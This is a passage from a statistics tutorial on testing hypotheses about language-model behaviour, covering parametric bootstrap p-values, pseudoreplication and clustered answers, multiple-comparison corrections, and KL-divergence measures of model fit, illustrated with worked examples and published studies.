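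4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until she has B simulated statistics.
5. Count how many of them are at least as large as the observed statistic, and call this number b.

The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

RDocumentation, a collection of manuals for the statistical language R, gives this formula in the notation of a 1997 textbook by Davison and Hinkley. Adding 1 to both numbers treats the observed data set as one more draw from the baseline, so the p-value is never zero.

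Suppose the researcher simulates 999 data sets and 46 of them give a statistic of 3.97 or more. The p-value is 47/1000, or 0.047. Another 999 data sets would give a slightly different count, so this estimate has a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/B), or 0.007. A 95% interval runs from about 0.034 to 0.060, so she can't tell whether the exact p-value is below 0.05. With 9,999 data sets the standard error would be 0.002, and with unlimited simulations the p-value would settle at about 0.048. The chi-squared formula gave 0.046, so it was accurate enough for this test.

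The same steps work for the model with a share w. About half of the simulated statistics will be zero, and the p-value will be near the correct 0.023 even if the researcher doesn't know about the boundary problem. If the model has a parameter with no meaning under the baseline, such as k, she searches over it in every simulated data set as she did in the real one, so the null distribution includes the effect of the search.

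If a learner updates its estimates after each payout, the simulation has to run trial by trial, so that each simulated choice affects the learner's estimates on the next trial. If later prompts list earlier choices, the simulated prompts must list the simulated choices.

### Resampling the observed answers

Another kind of bootstrap, which resamples the observed data with replacement, does not produce a null distribution. If the researcher resamples her 200 prompts this way, the rates of A in the new data sets will cluster around 0.62 with the cue and 0.48 without it, because the observed difference is still in the data. About half of the new data sets would give a statistic of at least 3.97, so treating them as a null distribution would give a p-value of about 0.5. The same would happen with almost any result, however strong.

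Resampling can estimate how uncertain the difference is. Here, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% interval from just above 0 to 28 points. Sprenger (2009), in *Science without (parametric) models*, examines this kind of resampling as an alternative to inference from an explicit parametric model. To get a null distribution with fewer assumptions, the researcher can shuffle the "cue" and "no cue" labels among the prompts, which removes any real link between the cue and the answers.

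### Mixtures, accuracy and cost

McLachlan (1987), in *On Bootstrapping the Likelihood Ratio Test Statistic for the Number of Components*, used the parametric bootstrap to test one normal distribution against a mixture of two, where the conditions behind the chi-squared result do not hold. A researcher could apply this test to a language model by measuring the log-odds of A on each prompt. Two clusters might mean that the network uses a procedure on some prompts and not on others. The researcher could then test two clusters against three, and so on. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) uses bootstrap p-values in this way to test m components against m + 1.

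Even when the chi-squared approximation is valid in principle, it may need a large sample. *A likelihood ratio test of a homoscedastic normal mixture* tests whether the components of a normal mixture have equal variances, and in its simulations the approximation was reasonable only with at least 2,000 observations and well-separated components. Samaraweera and Ellingson (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Likelihood Ratio Tests for the Power Spherical Distribution*, found a similar problem with data that consist of directions. When the directions were weakly concentrated and had 100 dimensions, the chi-squared test rejected a true null hypothesis too often with samples of up to 100. They recommend the parametric bootstrap for small samples and for data with many dimensions relative to the sample size.

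Assheton (2026) points out in *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows* that the bootstrap is still an approximation, because it simulates from the estimated parameters and not the true ones. This matters less for the likelihood-ratio statistic than for many others, since its null distribution in large samples hardly depends on the remaining parameters under the usual conditions. In the cue example, if the true rate under the baseline were 0.50 or 0.60 instead of 0.55, the p-value would be about 0.04 or 0.05, so the error in the estimated rate has little effect. When the null distribution depends more on unknown parameters, the researcher can repeat the simulation for several plausible values of them.

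The main drawback is computing time. With 999 simulated data sets and two models, one p-value takes 1,998 extra fits. These run quickly for the cue example, but at ten seconds per fit they would take more than five hours on one processor. Running a second bootstrap inside each simulated data set can improve accuracy, but it multiplies the number of fits again. Assheton proposes training a neural network once for a whole class of problems, which takes a few hours on a laptop, and then using it to compute a p-value for each new data set almost immediately. He has tested this approach on low-dimensional problems.

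### Stories with and without a clear signal

Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) encountered the boundary problem in *Unequal Voices*, a study of narratives written by language models. They asked whether texts about queer characters reveal the character's identity even without the words that name it. They took 102 texts about queer characters and 102 about other characters from each of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and removed those words. Three people then judged each text as queer or not queer.

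Their mixture model assumes that a share p of the texts is ambiguous, so that raters guess and answer "queer" half the time. On the remaining texts, raters answer "queer" at a rate θ. In the version of the paper revised in 2026, the results are as follows:

| Texts | Ambiguous share p | Rate θ on the others | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, queer characters | 0.62 | 0.99 | 69.38 |
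| Gemma, other characters | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1.77 |
| Llama, queer characters | 0.26 | 1.00 | 225.81 |
| Llama, other characters | 0.00 | 0.29 | 53.46 |

The appendix acknowledges that an ambiguous share of zero is on the boundary, which makes the chi-squared distribution inexact. Ghosal and colleagues use it anyway, with two degrees of freedom, and call it adequate for their sample sizes. They are right that it makes no difference for the three large statistics. Three raters can give only four possible counts of "queer" answers (0, 1, 2 or 3), so these counts can determine at most three free parameters. Even with three degrees of freedom, a chi-squared statistic above 50 has a probability of less than one in a billion.

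The choice of baseline matters more. The main text describes a baseline in which raters flip a coin on every text, while the appendix describes one that estimates their overall rate. The Llama texts about other characters show that the coin-flip baseline produced the statistics. For these texts, the ambiguous share is practically zero, so the mixture reduces to a single rate of 0.29, which is the same as the appendix's baseline. Against that baseline, the statistic should be about zero, but the reported value is 53.46, which is exactly the result of comparing a rate of 90 in 306 with a coin flip. The statistic therefore measures how far the raters were from guessing at random and is not evidence for a mixture. Ghosal and colleagues also noticed that the mixture had collapsed, and they dismissed the large value as a statistical artifact.

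The same baseline inflates the statistics for queer characters. Judging by the fitted values, a single rate of "queer" answers would account for most of both statistics. That would leave roughly 20 for Gemma and 40 for Llama, still far more than one extra parameter should add by chance. So there is probably still evidence that these texts differ in how clearly they signal identity, although it is weaker than it appears from the published statistics. A parametric bootstrap could check this with little computation by simulating three ratings for each of 102 texts from one fitted rate, then fitting the single rate and the mixture to every simulated data set.

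The result for Gemma's other texts is less secure. The raters used a five-point scale, and the study counts "undecided" as "queer". Counting it as "not queer" raises the statistic from 1.77 to 66.29. Much of that increase comes from the coin-flip baseline, since the recoding lowers the raters' overall rate of "queer" ratings from nearly 50% to about 30%.

### Simulating from both models

The bootstrap so far simulates only from the baseline. If neither model is a special case of the other, the researcher can also simulate from the mechanism model. This is the cross-fitting method, which Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*. It measures how well each model can imitate the other:

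1. Simulate many data sets from model A, fit both models to each one, and record the difference in fit.
2. Do the same with data sets from model B.
3. See which of the two distributions makes the observed difference more likely.

If the distributions hardly overlap, the data can separate the models. If they overlap almost completely, no rule for choosing between the models will work well. An observed difference that is unusual under both distributions suggests that both models are wrong.

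In the cue example, the noisy rule's log-likelihood is 0.96 higher than the baseline's. The chi-squared distribution could not show whether this lead is large, but the parametric bootstrap can. The lead is at least 0.96 in about 62% of data sets simulated from the fitted noisy rule, but in only about 3% of those simulated from the fitted baseline. A lead this large would therefore be unusual if the baseline were true, but not if the noisy rule were.

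The result can depend on which parameter values generate the data. In the data-informed version, the researcher resamples the observed data, fits the models to the resampled data, and simulates new data from the fitted values. In the data-uninformed version, the researcher draws parameter values at random from preset ranges. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) compares the two versions using three simple models of forgetting. One gives the probability of recalling an item after time t as (1 + t)⁻ᵃ, and the other two add a second parameter, b, in different places.

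They simulated data from each model in turn and checked how often each method identified the source, in 54 situations that differed in noise, number of data points, thoroughness of fitting and number of bootstrap samples. The data-informed version rarely did better than picking the model with the better fit, and often did worse. The data-uninformed version did consistently better. One likely reason is that fitting both models to the same observations makes them produce similar data, even if one of them could produce very different data with other parameters.

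The 62% and 3% above come from fitted rates, so the same caution applies to them. A researcher who draws the parameters from ranges instead has to choose those ranges and defend them, much as she has to defend the priors for a Bayes factor. Schultheis and Naidu also extended the method to three or more models by comparing the whole set of fits at once, instead of one difference at a time.

### Testing the comparison before using it

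A model-recovery table applies the same idea to a method of choosing between models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate, applies the method, and counts how often it picks the right one. For AIC and BIC in the cue example, the table would look like this:

| Source of the simulated answers | AIC picks the mechanism model | BIC picks the mechanism model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a rate of 0.55 | 18% | 2% |
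| Mechanism model, with rates of 0.62 and 0.48 | 74% | 37% |

The 18% is slightly above the 16% from the chi-squared approximation because the answers come in whole numbers. Earlier, BIC favoured the baseline and AIC did not. The second row shows that with 200 prompts, BIC would favour the baseline 63% of the time even if the cue had an effect as large as the observed one. With 800 prompts, it would detect the effect about 92% of the time. The researcher could have learned this before collecting any answers by choosing an effect size that would interest her and simulating from it.

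More prompts help only if the candidate models predict different answers. Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, argue that psychologists usually test a model on how well it fits the observed data and pay little attention to what other data it could fit. They examine how well one model fits data generated by another, which shows how distinguishable the models are and how informative an experiment is.

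The original cue prompts, for example, could not separate a network that follows the cue on 27% of prompts from one in which the cue adds 0.57 to the score of A. To tell them apart, the researcher could look for prompts on which the network has a different habit:

| Rate of A without the cue | Rate with the cue, if the network follows it on 27% of prompts | Rate with the cue, if it adds 0.57 to A's score |
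|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Prompts on which the network nearly always answers A would barely help distinguish the two procedures, because both predict nearly the same rate of A's. Prompts on which it rarely answers A are far better. If the cue is added to 100 of these, the first procedure predicts about 34 A's and the second about 16. A cut-off of 25 would identify the right procedure about 98% of the time, assuming that the cue is equally strong on the new prompts and that the researcher knows how often the network answers A without it.

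### When the simulation misleads

A wrong baseline produces a wrong null distribution, and running more simulations doesn't correct it. Suppose that only the common phrase matters in the cue example, at the rates fitted earlier. Because most prompts with the cue also contain the phrase, the statistic for the cue would reach 3.97 in about 39% of samples, compared with 5% under the single-rate baseline. A researcher who simulates from the single-rate baseline would therefore often conclude that the cue has an effect when it doesn't. She should instead simulate from the phrase-only model and test whether adding the cue improves the fit. The improvement is 0.13, with a p-value of about 0.7.

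Simulating every answer independently can also make the null distribution too narrow if answers to similar prompts tend to agree. Simulated answers may be the wrong null for claims about a network's internals, so researchers sometimes compare a proposed circuit with randomly chosen circuits instead.

Failed optimisation causes a less visible error. Fitting programs search for the highest peak of the likelihood, but with mixture models they often stop at a lower one. If the larger model gets stuck when fitted to the simulated data sets, the simulated statistics are too small and the p-value is too low. If it gets stuck when fitted to the real data, the observed statistic is too small and the test may miss a real effect. A negative statistic shows that a fit failed, since nested models can't produce one if both fits reach their highest peaks.

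The usual precaution is to start the search from several places, including the baseline's best fit, and to treat real and simulated data the same way. *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models* (2026) uses eight starting points for each of 250 simulated data sets. Ghosal and colleagues ran their fitting procedure 50 times from random starts. For Gemma's texts about other characters, the estimates of θ had a standard deviation of 0.18 across runs, so the 0.37 in the table means little.

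A small p-value is evidence against the baseline, but other models may explain the data as well as the mechanism does. The raters' answers in the narrative study are hard to reconcile with a single rate for all texts. They are consistent with a division into clear and ambiguous texts, but also with gradual differences in how strongly texts suggest an identity. Choosing between these accounts would require fitting the gradual one too, and with only three raters per text, the two might be hard to tell apart.

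The researcher can also check the mechanism model directly by simulating data from it and comparing the simulations with features of the real data that she did not use to fit it. If only the cue mattered, prompts with the phrase would still have a rate of A about 8 percentage points higher than prompts without it, because most of them contain the cue. The observed gap is 20 points, and only about 6% of the simulated data sets have a gap at least that large.

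## Which observations count as independent evidence

For every result in the cue example so far, we treated the 200 answers as independent, meaning that one answer doesn't help predict another once we know the two rates. A language model can produce thousands more answers in minutes, but many would add little evidence, and none of the methods detects this by itself.

### Counting every answer twice

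Suppose the researcher runs her 200 prompts again at temperature zero and gets the same answers. She adds them to her file, which now has 124 A's in 200 answers with the cue and 96 in 200 without it.

| | Original 200 answers | Every answer counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 3.97 | 7.95 |
| p-value | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| BIC favours | Baseline, by 1.325 | Mechanism model, by 1.955 |
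| Bayes factor for the mechanism model, uniform priors | 1.25 | 6.5 |

BIC now favors the other model and the p-value is about a tenth of what it was, although the copied answers add no information. With ten copies of each answer, the p-value would be about 3 in 10 billion.

The likelihood is wrong because both models multiply the probabilities of 400 answers as if each repeat could have come out differently. Once we know the first answer to a prompt, the repeat has a probability of 1, so the correct log-likelihoods are the original ones. Changing only the sample size in BIC's penalty from 400 to 200 would make the error worse, because the smaller penalty would increase the mechanism model's lead to 2.65.

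Pseudoreplication, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term, is the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) use the term in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives a typical case, in which a researcher collects 1,000 answers from one language model and analyses them as 1,000 participants. The resulting confidence intervals are much too narrow.

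### Which claim each observation supports

Whether an answer counts as new evidence depends on the claim. In the table below, a template is a fixed text with slots for names, numbers or phrases, and a training seed is the random number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

| The researcher adds | Claim this helps to test |
|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one prompt | How often this network gives each answer to this exact prompt |
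| Rewordings of one template | Whether the result depends on details of this template's wording |
| Different items | How this network behaves on the task in general |
| Separate conversations | How this network adapts in the course of a conversation |
| Training seeds | What this training procedure tends to produce |
| Model families | Whether the result holds for language models more widely |

Separate answers to the same prompt are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a thousand of them measure that distribution well. But for a claim about how the network responds to cues in general, they are evidence from only one prompt. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) goes too far in arguing that the same prompt does not yield independent trials, even at a high temperature, because every answer comes from the same distribution.

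Treating each conversation, rather than each choice, as an independent observation is safer, and it matters most when the procedure has a memory. In a slot-machine game, an unlucky run of early payouts can affect every later choice. A learning model's running estimates account for some of this dependence, but anything the model leaves out, such as a habit that forms early in the game, still links the choices.

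Repeating the same prompt more times also soon adds little information. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats per prompt raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Repeats average out only the randomness within each prompt, so the differences between prompts remain.

### Effective sample size

Most real data fall somewhere between exact copies and independent answers. Suppose the 200 prompts in the cue example came from 20 templates, ten with the cue and ten without, each in ten wordings. Answers to different wordings of one template will tend to agree. A formula from survey research, Kish's design effect, measures the cost:

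design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per template, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same template after allowing for the cue. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by it gives a rough correction:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Corrected statistic | p-value |
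|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3.97 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 2.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 is enough to triple the p-value. A correlation of that size would arise if the rate of A varied across templates with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. For the duplicated answers, m is 2 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 2 and the correction brings 7.95 back to 3.97.

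The correction would be wrong if each template appeared in five wordings with the cue and five without. A template that favours A would then raise both rates, so its influence would largely cancel out in the difference between them. The researcher therefore has to consider how she assigned the cue as well as how strongly the answers correlate.

Shared templates can even make results look less variable than they would with independent questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) re-analyses a study that tested 25 language models on school mathematics, using 100 templates with 50 versions of each. The study arranged these into 50 data sets, each containing one version of every template. Accuracy varied less between the data sets than it would if the questions were independent, probably because all 50 contain the same easy and hard templates. This variation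 measures how much accuracy depends on the names and numbers in a problem, but not how much it would change with 100 new templates.

### What temperature zero does to sampling error

At temperatures above zero, sampling error comes from both the random draw of each answer and the choice of prompts. Temperature zero removes the random draw, so a p-value then concerns only the other prompts the researcher might have used. If she cares only about her 200 prompts, no sampling error remains, and the result of 62 against 48 describes them exactly.

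Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the estimate more precise for prompts in general. Suppose the network's probability of A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. A single answer to a randomly chosen prompt then has a variance of 1/4 at either temperature. At a temperature of 1, differences between prompts contribute 1/12 of that 1/4 and the random draw contributes the other 1/6. Averaging ten samples per prompt reduces the random part to 1/60 and the total to 1/10. At temperature zero, the network always answers A if its probability is above one half and B otherwise, so the whole 1/4 comes from differences between prompts and repeats can't reduce it. The researcher would need 250 prompts at temperature zero to match the precision of 100 prompts with ten samples each at a temperature of 1. According to Didenko and colleagues, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against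 temperature zero for this reason.

Temperature zero also changes what the researcher measures. If a network gives A a probability of 0.62 on every prompt with the cue and 0.48 on every prompt without it, then at temperature zero it would answer A to all 100 prompts with the cue and B to all the others. The likelihood-ratio statistic would be 277, although the cue shifts the probability of A by only 14 percentage points.

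Repeated runs at temperature zero are not always identical in practice. Didenko and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large open-weight model. The differences came from how the server groups requests into batches, and they disappeared when the company used software whose results don't depend on the batch. This variation can't replace sampling, because it doesn't follow the network's probabilities.

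### Building the dependence into the analysis

The simplest remedy is to average the answers within each template and analyse the averages. Clustered standard errors use the individual answers instead, and they grow as answers within a cluster become more correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes them as a "sliding scale" between one observation per cluster and full independence. A common minimum for using them is about 50 clusters. According to Didenko and colleagues, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 clusters.

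A hierarchical model gives each template its own rate of A, drawn from a shared distribution, and estimates how widely those rates vary. The cue then supports the mechanism model only if it explains more than ordinary differences between templates do. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian version of this for small evaluations with clustered questions, where simpler intervals fail. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses mixed-effects models, a related method, to estimate how much of the variance comes from prompts, language models and repeated samples.

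For cross-validation, the researcher should hold out whole templates. If she holds out one wording of a template and leaves the other nine in the data, a flexible model can predict the held-out answer by memorizing the template.

A parametric bootstrap has to simulate the clustering too. For the duplicated data, she would simulate 200 answers and copy each one. The simulated statistics would double along with the observed one, and the p-value would return to about 0.048. For the 20 templates, she would first draw a rate for each template and then simulate its ten answers. If ρ is 0.1, the statistic would reach 3.97 in about 15% of these data sets even though the cue had no effect.

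Cluster resampling does not require a model of how the answers depend on each other. The researcher draws whole templates, conversations or participants at random with replacement, keeps all the answers from each one, and repeats the comparison on every new data set.

### Resampling simulated participants

Marks and Vollberg applied cluster resampling to a difference in BIC in their preprint *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026). They had language models rate how gains and losses of money would feel, then choose between gambles and sure amounts. They simulated 30 participants for each language model and condition. Each participant was a separate series of requests with its own seed, which fixed the gambles and their order.

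Marks and Vollberg wanted to know whether a participant's ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did. The best test came from a condition in which the prompt listed the participant's earlier ratings. They resampled whole participants 2,000 times, refitting the choice models and recording the BIC difference each time. Their p-value is twice the share of resamples in which that difference fell on the less common side of zero. Comparing the resampled differences with zero, rather than with the observed difference, avoids the mistake of using them as a null distribution.

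In a gambling task with Moonshot AI's language model kimi-k2.5, the ratings model beat the best money model by 408.5 (95% interval 257.7 to 562.8) and led in every resample. In a stock-trading task, the ratings model led by 182.5, but the interval ran from −63.3 to 390.5 and the p-value was 0.16. The usual conversion to odds would turn that 182.5 into more than 10³⁹ to 1 in favour of the ratings model, but it treats about 1,350 choices by 30 participants as independent.

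Even in the gambling task, where the result was clear, differences between participants in how they valued money could account for the ratings model's lead. The ratings model used a separate function for each participant, while the money models used one set of parameters for all 30. Marks and Vollberg therefore also fitted a money model to each participant separately, with 90 parameters in total. It had a lower BIC than the ratings model in both tasks (819.4 against 984.8, and 770.6 against 786.7). The intervals may also be too narrow, because the resampling held each participant's fitted ratings function fixed.

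Resampling can't add variation that the data lack. In the stock-trading task, three combinations of language model and condition produced identical choices, because the participants saw the same gambles and almost always chose by expected value. Bootstrapping these data gave a loss aversion estimate of 1.106, with an interval from 1.101 to 1.115. But these participants never took a gamble whose gain equalled its loss, and any value slightly above 1 would reproduce that. Marks and Vollberg label the estimates uninterpretable. The three data sets also count as only one when choosing between money models, even though they come from two companies' language models.

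### Participants who hardly differ

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) found almost no differences between simulated participants. In one of its games, an employee decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer-run employer decides whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people played the employee, as did 49 to 100 runs of each combination of language model and prompt. A hierarchical model estimated the variance in learning parameters within each group, which was near zero for every language-model group.

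Runs this similar give a stable picture of one language model under one prompt, but they can't replace a sample of different people. Among the human players, those who gave more weight to what the employer expected of them switched more often and earned more. Sohail and colleagues ran the same regressions on the language models but consider the results interpretable only for people, since the runs' parameters hardly varied. More runs would make the comparison between this setup and the human group more precise, but they wouldn't show how other prompts or language models behave.

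A large number of choices can also contain little information. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek's model chose to work in only 1.4% of about 7,500 rounds. A reinforcement-learning model still beat a model without learning by 99.5 in leave-one-out score, with a standard error of 25.1. But when the researchers simulated choices from the reinforcement-learning model, it chose to work in 66% of rounds.

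### Training seeds and model families

For claims about training, each training run counts as one independent observation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Their Multi-Bootstrap method resamples training runs and test items separately, so its confidence interval reflects variation in both. On one task, the original BERT scored higher than all 25 new versions. Small differences in the training setup may explain this, but a researcher with only the original could not have known that its score was unusual.

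Suppose the researcher in the cue example trains five networks with different seeds and tests each on 200 new prompts. The cue changes the rate of A by 14, 3, 20, −2 and 9 percentage points. Pooling all 1,000 answers gives a p-value of about 0.005. Treating the five differences as the data gives an average of 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 20 and a p-value of 0.09. The second analysis is the right one for a claim about the training procedure.

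Training a model from a new seed takes a lot of compute, since each BERT run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. Public collections of trained models reduce the need for new runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, help researchers follow its development, but 28 checkpoints from one run all come from one seed.

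Claims about language models in general need evidence from different model families, and even these may share training text. The mathematics study's 25 language models included several sizes and versions of the same models. ICLR Blogposts therefore repeated the comparison between original and altered problems with one model from each of seven families. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. With only seven pairs, the smallest possible p-value for this test is about 0.016, however large the differences are.

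### Trying many comparisons

A researcher who tries five mechanism models, four prompt styles and three checkpoints has 60 chances to find a good result. The best result may be due to luck, as with a search through 50 prompt features, so reporting it alone would be misleading. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes researchers who run dozens of prompt formats and temperatures and then present the one significant result as a single planned test.

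The standard Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive among m tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, also standard, limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

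Suppose the researcher tests five cues and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.046. The first two are significant under Holm's method, while all five are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a claim that depends on one particular cue, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for cues worth further study. Marks and Vollberg used Benjamini–Hochberg for their ratings data. In one case, the unadjusted interval for a difference between gains and losses excluded zero, but the result was not significant after the correction.

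Either correction has to include every comparison the researcher made. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for all pairwise comparisons between language models, including those a user might not have reported. A researcher who chooses among mechanism models by BIC or a Bayes factor can use a parametric bootstrap that repeats the search, if she kept a record of everything she tried.

### Fixed candidates or fresh data

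The researcher can avoid most of these corrections by fixing her candidates in advance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the prompts, the language model's version and settings, and the analysis before collecting data. It suggests one or a few main comparisons, with Holm's correction if there are several, and asks researchers to disclose the prompts they abandoned. A p-value from a preregistered test is easier to interpret because readers don't have to guess how many other analyses the researcher would have tried.

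But a fixed list can omit the right explanation. In the cue example, it would probably have left out the common phrase, which the researcher noticed only after she had seen the answers. Language models often behave in ways that nobody predicted, so a ban on exploration would lead researchers to miss some correct explanations.

A researcher can explore freely and then test the best candidate once on fresh data. This is usually the better choice with a language model, because new answers are easy to generate. The workflow paper allows for it through registration in several stages. What counts as fresh data depends on the claim. A claim about a task needs new templates, because new samples from the old prompts would repeat any accidental effects of their wording. A claim about training needs models trained from new seeds.

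Researchers may be unable to collect fresh data when a company controls the language model. Marks and Vollberg tested one base model, meaning one without fine-tuning, before correcting an error in their prompts. The provider withdrew the model before they could test it again, so they report those results only as preliminary. If a model might disappear or a new training run would cost too much, researchers should set aside part of the data before they start exploring.

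## Comparing complete next-token distributions

A researcher who can read the network's probabilities does not need to sample answers. In the cue example, she would record the probability of A for each prompt, such as 0.62, instead of a single A or B. She can then directly measure how far each statistical model's probabilities are from the network's.

### From likelihood ratios to KL divergence

The usual measure is the KL divergence. If the network gives each possible token y a probability p(y), and a statistical model gives it m(y), then

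KL(network ‖ model) = sum over all y of p(y) × ln [p(y) / m(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-probability per token that the model loses compared with the network's distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

KL divergences also determine how fast a likelihood ratio grows. If the researcher sampled one token, it would add ln [m(y) / b(y)] to the log-likelihood ratio, where b is the baseline. Since m/b equals p/b divided by p/m, averaging over the tokens the network could produce gives

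expected log-likelihood ratio per token = KL(network ‖ baseline) − KL(network ‖ mechanism model)

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity for whole sequences, in which each token becomes part of the context for the next.

The probabilities can also distinguish the two readings of the cue data. If the network gives A a probability of 0.62 on every prompt with the cue and 0.48 on every other prompt, the mechanism model has a divergence of zero and the baseline has an average divergence of 0.0099 nats. Multiplying 0.0099 by twice the number of answers gives the likelihood-ratio statistic of 3.97 again. If the network instead gives each answer a probability of 1, the baseline's average divergence is 0.688 nats and the mechanism model's is 0.678. The difference is still 0.0099, so the sampled answers give the same statistic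 in both cases. But the mechanism model matches the network's probabilities exactly in the first case and is barely better than the baseline in the second.

The researcher fits a model to probabilities by choosing the parameters that minimise the average divergence over her prompts. Maximum likelihood would give the same estimates if she drew an unlimited number of answers from every prompt.

### Significance without a better fit

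Suppose the baseline has a divergence of 0.012 nats from the network and the mechanism model has 0.010. Each sampled token adds 0.002 to the expected log-likelihood ratio:

| Sampled tokens | Expected log-likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 20 | about 500 million |

Both models fit exactly as well in the last row as in the first. These divergences would arise, for example, if the network always gave A a probability of 0.50, the baseline predicted 0.577 and the mechanism model predicted 0.570. After 10,000 tokens, the researcher would have overwhelming evidence for 0.570 over 0.577, although both are wrong by at least seven percentage points. A Bayes factor would lead to much the same conclusion, because its penalty for extra parameters grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

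A researcher can make almost any difference between two models statistically significant by sampling enough tokens. The size of each model's misfit is more informative, so she should report that instead. The choice of prompts still adds uncertainty, which she can estimate by cluster resampling.

### The share of misfit removed

A simple measure of absolute fit is the share of the baseline's misfit that the mechanism model removes:

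share removed = 1 − KL(network ‖ mechanism model) / KL(network ‖ baseline)

With divergences of 0.010 and 0.012, this share is 17%. The share is 100% if the mechanism model matches the network exactly, zero if it does only as well as the baseline, and negative if it does worse. In the two readings of the cue data, the shares are 100% and 1.4%.

The share of misfit removed depends heavily on the baseline. Against a poor baseline with a divergence of 1 nat, the same mechanism model would remove 99% of the misfit. The researcher should therefore report the divergences as well. A divergence of 0.010 nats is small, because the model's probabilities for the network's tokens are only about 1% too low on average (as a geometric mean). A baseline that is already that close leaves little for any mechanism to improve.

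A model of a two-choice task gives zero probability to every token except the two answers, while the network always gives the other tokens a little, which makes the divergence infinite. The researcher can rescale the network's probabilities so that the allowed answers sum to 1, and report their total probability before rescaling. In experiments by Chlon and colleagues, two open-weight Qwen2.5 models gave the allowed symbols over 99.8% of the probability after 256 examples, but only 84% to 91% after four. With few examples, rescaling can therefore hide a substantial part of the network's behaviour.

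### Memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues compared complete predictions in this way for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used regression and classification settings as well as the urns. In each setting, they trained networks on a fixed number of tasks drawn from a wider distribution, where a task is one urn, one regression equation or one labelled item.

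| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls from an urn | Averages the urns seen in training, weighted by how well they match the balls so far | Counts the balls so far and adds one for each type |
| Noisy linear regression | Averages the equations seen in training, weighted by how well they match the examples | Fits a new equation to the examples, with coefficients shrunk towards zero |
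| Labelling a noisy copy of an earlier item | Compares the copy with the items seen in training and ignores the examples in the prompt | Compares the copy with the items in the prompt and uses their labels |

Both predictors are Bayesian, but the memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution that those tasks came from.

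To place a network between the two, the researchers used a relative distance:

relative distance = ½ × (1 + [d(network, generalising) − d(network, memorising)] / d(generalising, memorising))

Here d measures the difference between two sets of predictions. For the urn and classification tasks, d was the average of the KL divergences in both directions. The relative distance is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one.

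For example, suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the prompt shows three red balls and a blue one. The memorising predictor assigns the first urn a probability of 0.94 and gives red a probability of 0.765. The generalising predictor gives red (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.667. If the network gives 0.70, and d is the absolute difference between probabilities, the relative distance is 0.34.

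The measure can be misleading when a network resembles neither predictor. In the same example, a network that assigned red a probability of only 0.05 would have a relative distance of 0, the same as the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances.

### A model with three fitted parameters

Wurgaft and colleagues then tried to predict the networks' outputs from the amount of training and the number of tasks. Their model averages the two predictors:

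prediction = w × memorising + (1 − w) × generalising

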